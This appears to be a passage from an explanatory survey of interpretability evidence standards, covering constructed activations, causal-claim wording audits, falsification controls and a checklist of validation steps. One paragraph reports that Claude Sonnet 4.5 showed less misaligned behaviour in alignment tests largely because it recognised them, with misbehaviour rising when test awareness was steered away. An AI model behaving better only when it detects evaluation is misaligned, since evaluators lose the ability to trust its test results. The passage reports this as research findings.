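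Every entry holds only for the inputs and the output measure that the researcher used.

### When construction is the stronger test

Construction gives stronger evidence than activation patching about what an activation contains. A patch can copy the strength without anyone noticing, but a constructed activation includes it only if the description or the construction method puts it there. Construction also gives stronger evidence than scrubbing when the explanation specifies a code, as the two formulas for the strength show.

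We might expect a successful construction to imply that patching would succeed at the same place, but it doesn't. Consider $(0, 0, 0, s(1+m)/4)$. This vector gives the correct output on all four inputs, with no error at all, by using a coordinate that is 0 in every ordinary run. Copying that coordinate between ordinary runs changes nothing. If a constructed activation works and a patch of the same coordinates doesn't, the researcher should suspect a dormant route. (A successful patch doesn't rule one out, since the illusory direction $v$ passed both tests.)

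Scrubbing is the better test when an explanation is too vague to turn into a vector or covers many parts of the network at once. A constructed activation usually replaces one vector while the rest of the run stays real, as when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced only the first number in a sum. Scrubbing can also use more natural values. In the small network, the scrubbed second coordinate is always ±1 or ±2, but the constructed one is ±1.5, which never occurs. If a later unit responded only to sizes between 1 and 2, only the constructed activation would trigger it.

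A patch can be the better test of a claim about what an activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* illustrates this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic researchers had found a "Texas" feature in Claude Haiku 3.5. When they suppressed it and put in a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". A vector rebuilt from the words "the Lone Star State" might preserve the answer "Austin", but those words only identify Texas and don't describe how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The California swap tests one step of that path by checking the prediction that the answer will change to California's capital.

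The paper suggests a similar check for written explanations. The researcher edits the part that describes what the activation does and rebuilds the vector. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score isn't evidence for that part. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and see whether its behaviour changes as the edited text predicts.

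### Pearl's ladder and the wording of claims

Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence should be before they make a causal claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, base their standard on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. They explain its three rungs using a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Evidence | What it supports |
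|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that the model answered harmfully, a particular change would have led it to refuse | The change would have worked in this run |

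Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues put probing on the lowest rung, ablation and activation patching on the middle one, and causal scrubbing on the top one. They don't classify the constructed-activation test, but it seems to belong with patching when researchers report its average effect over many inputs.

Counterfactual questions, the top rung, are easier to answer for a network than for a patient. A doctor can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one vector. It is harder to decide which change the question refers to. For example, suppose we ask what the small network would have produced on the input $(s=+1, m=1)$ if the sign had been negative. The output is 0 if we change only the first coordinate, and −2 if we change the second as well. Joshi and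 colleagues similarly argue that a counterfactual claim needs a model of what stays fixed.

They also tested whether papers word their claims too strongly, using 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5% had wording that could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. Most were one rung too high, typically because the paper called a patching result "the circuit" for a behaviour. Another 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, as when a paper trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" something.

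The figure depends on how the claims are coded. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding under human oversight and treated hedged claims as if they had no hedge. A more lenient treatment of conventional phrases lowers the share to 47.0%. When seven language models coded the same claims from a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The coding rules also put "encodes" on the top rung, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts it on the lowest, so a probing paper could follow the checklist and still count as overstated. They stress that the audit measures wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

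### Undisclosed assumptions

Lin and Liu want authors to disclose the assumptions that connect an experiment to its causal conclusion, as economists do. Under their proposal, a paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy behind it. It would then list its assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each main one, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

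- The patched components account for every causal pathway.
- The patch doesn't activate a dormant one.
- The output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

Lin and Liu followed their audit of ten papers with one of thirty. The two coders found no section on these assumptions in any of the thirty. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders, 19 to 26 of the papers used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions. But the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They could not have seen an assumptions section in the main text, so their finding none is very weak evidence that the papers lacked one. The smaller audit did search the main texts, and six of those ten papers discussed their assumptions in part.

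The proposal is useful even if the audits are weak. For a constructed-activation test, the assumptions might be that the vector acts through routes that ordinary inputs use, that the method of building it adds no information of its own, and that the output measure captures the behaviour. The first fails for the vector that uses only the fourth coordinate, the second for a reconstructor that works out an answer missing from the text, and the third for the mean output of the small network. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and ways to refute them.

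### Controls that could falsify a claim

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks for experiments instead of disclosures, and mainly for a control that repeats the intervention as closely as possible but removes the identity of the variable under test. Only the part of the effect that exceeds the control's counts as evidence.

The test case was whether a model uses the real cause of an answer when it later explains that answer. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The three main models then chose that option 64–68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

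One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the output measure by 0.194 when the copied activations came from a run with the same expert opinion, and by 0.189 when they came from a run where the expert had named a different option. Nearly all of the effect was therefore independent of which option the expert had named. Without the second measurement, the first would have looked like evidence that information about the expert's choice had reached the explanation.

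Another experiment found directions that predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Erasing them in Llama-3.2-3B had a larger effect than erasing random directions that followed the activations' normal variation. But erasing directions fitted the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, above the 50% limit that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

Even the original effect was only 0.28% as large as the effect of actually changing the expert's opinion. The experiment therefore shows that shuffled labels can catch a false positive that random directions miss, but not how often this happens with large effects. In the helix experiments, where the effect was large, shuffling the numbers removed almost all of it. Shuffling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared, so the control removed slightly more than the variable's identity.

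A failed control supports only the conclusion "not established", because the explanation could still draw on the expert's opinion in another way. Passing isn't enough either, because one result in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard even though the real direction had changed the activation about three times as much as the shuffled direction and twelve times as much as the random one.

### Usefulness instead of completeness

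A different response is to stop aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers should measure their progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks chosen because success on them would indicate progress towards a real goal.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete description of any activation to do this.

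The DeepMind team also regrets how it evaluated sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024. It compared them by reconstruction error and sparsity, but couldn't tell what a lower but nonzero error meant for their usefulness. It learned more from testing practical predictions, such as that probes built on a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data. These predictions mostly turned out to be false. The criticism of reconstruction error also applies to sufficiency scores, because a score of 86% doesn't show what a researcher can safely do with the explanation.

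Practical tasks also allow comparisons with simpler methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, where steering with the difference between two average activations scored 84.5 and an SAE version scored 42.3. (The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap.)

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. For example, to use the 8% from the Sonnet 4.5 result as an indication of how the model would behave when it doesn't suspect a test, the researchers have to assume that subtracting the vector didn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. One way to check this is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size.

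Other readers of the DeepMind post objected that judging research by its expected impact discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries. Some replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The tests in this literature can't settle that disagreement, but the standard of evidence can depend on the claim. A reliable steering vector may be enough for control, while a claim to have described everything the model uses in an activation needs a sufficiency test.

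### An order of checks for a constructed activation

Barez and colleagues warn that thorough evaluation may take too many resources for large studies, and AI agents don't yet solve this problem. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits with known explanations. The stronger agents usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but often failed when they tried to test them. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

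A sensible order therefore starts with the checks most likely to explain away the whole result:

1. Compare the constructed activation with matched baselines. The real activation gives a realistic target and the average activation gives a floor, while another formula with as many coefficients shows whether this description is special. Without these, the score has no scale. The researcher should also measure how much each replacement changes the activation, since a larger change can have a larger effect whatever it represents.

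2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole fitting procedure. A flexible procedure can produce an effective vector even when the description is wrong. Random vectors don't test for this, because they don't go through the same fitting.

3. Build activations for values that were left out of the fit. A lookup table would pass the shuffled-label check, since it works only with the right labels, but it has no entry for a new value. Choices such as the layer also need fresh data. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh found an apparent effect on the data used for such choices, and it disappeared on the final test data.

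4. Measure the error on each held-out input, using a tolerance fixed in advance, and examine the largest errors. The average can stay the same while the constructed activation is wrong on every input, and a variable that matters only rarely barely affects even the average error.

5. Check that later layers stay within their natural range. A vector can have no error on any input and still work through a dormant route, as $(0, 0, 0, s(1+m)/4)$ does. Holding the fourth coordinate at 0 reduces its output to 0. In a real model, clamping the later neurons is the closest equivalent, though an imperfect one.

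6. Remove the described part from the real activation and keep the remainder. The earlier checks can show that the description is enough, but not that the network relies on it. For the sign-only explanation, the remainder is $(0, s(m-1.5), 0, 0)$, which gives $s \cdot y = -0.5$ for weak inputs and $0.5$ for strong ones. The average is 0, so the described part looks fully necessary, but the individual outputs still reveal the missing strength. If the behaviour survives in full, the network has another source for it, such as undescribed information or a backup.

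7. Repeat the test on a second task that uses the same activation. A description can be sufficient for one task because that task barely needs what is missing. If the small network had a second output that reported the strength, the sign-only activation would give 1.5 every time and would be useless for that task. The helix, for example, came much closer to the real activation on subtraction than on an equation whose answer was just the number. This check comes last because each new task needs its own baselines and error measurements.
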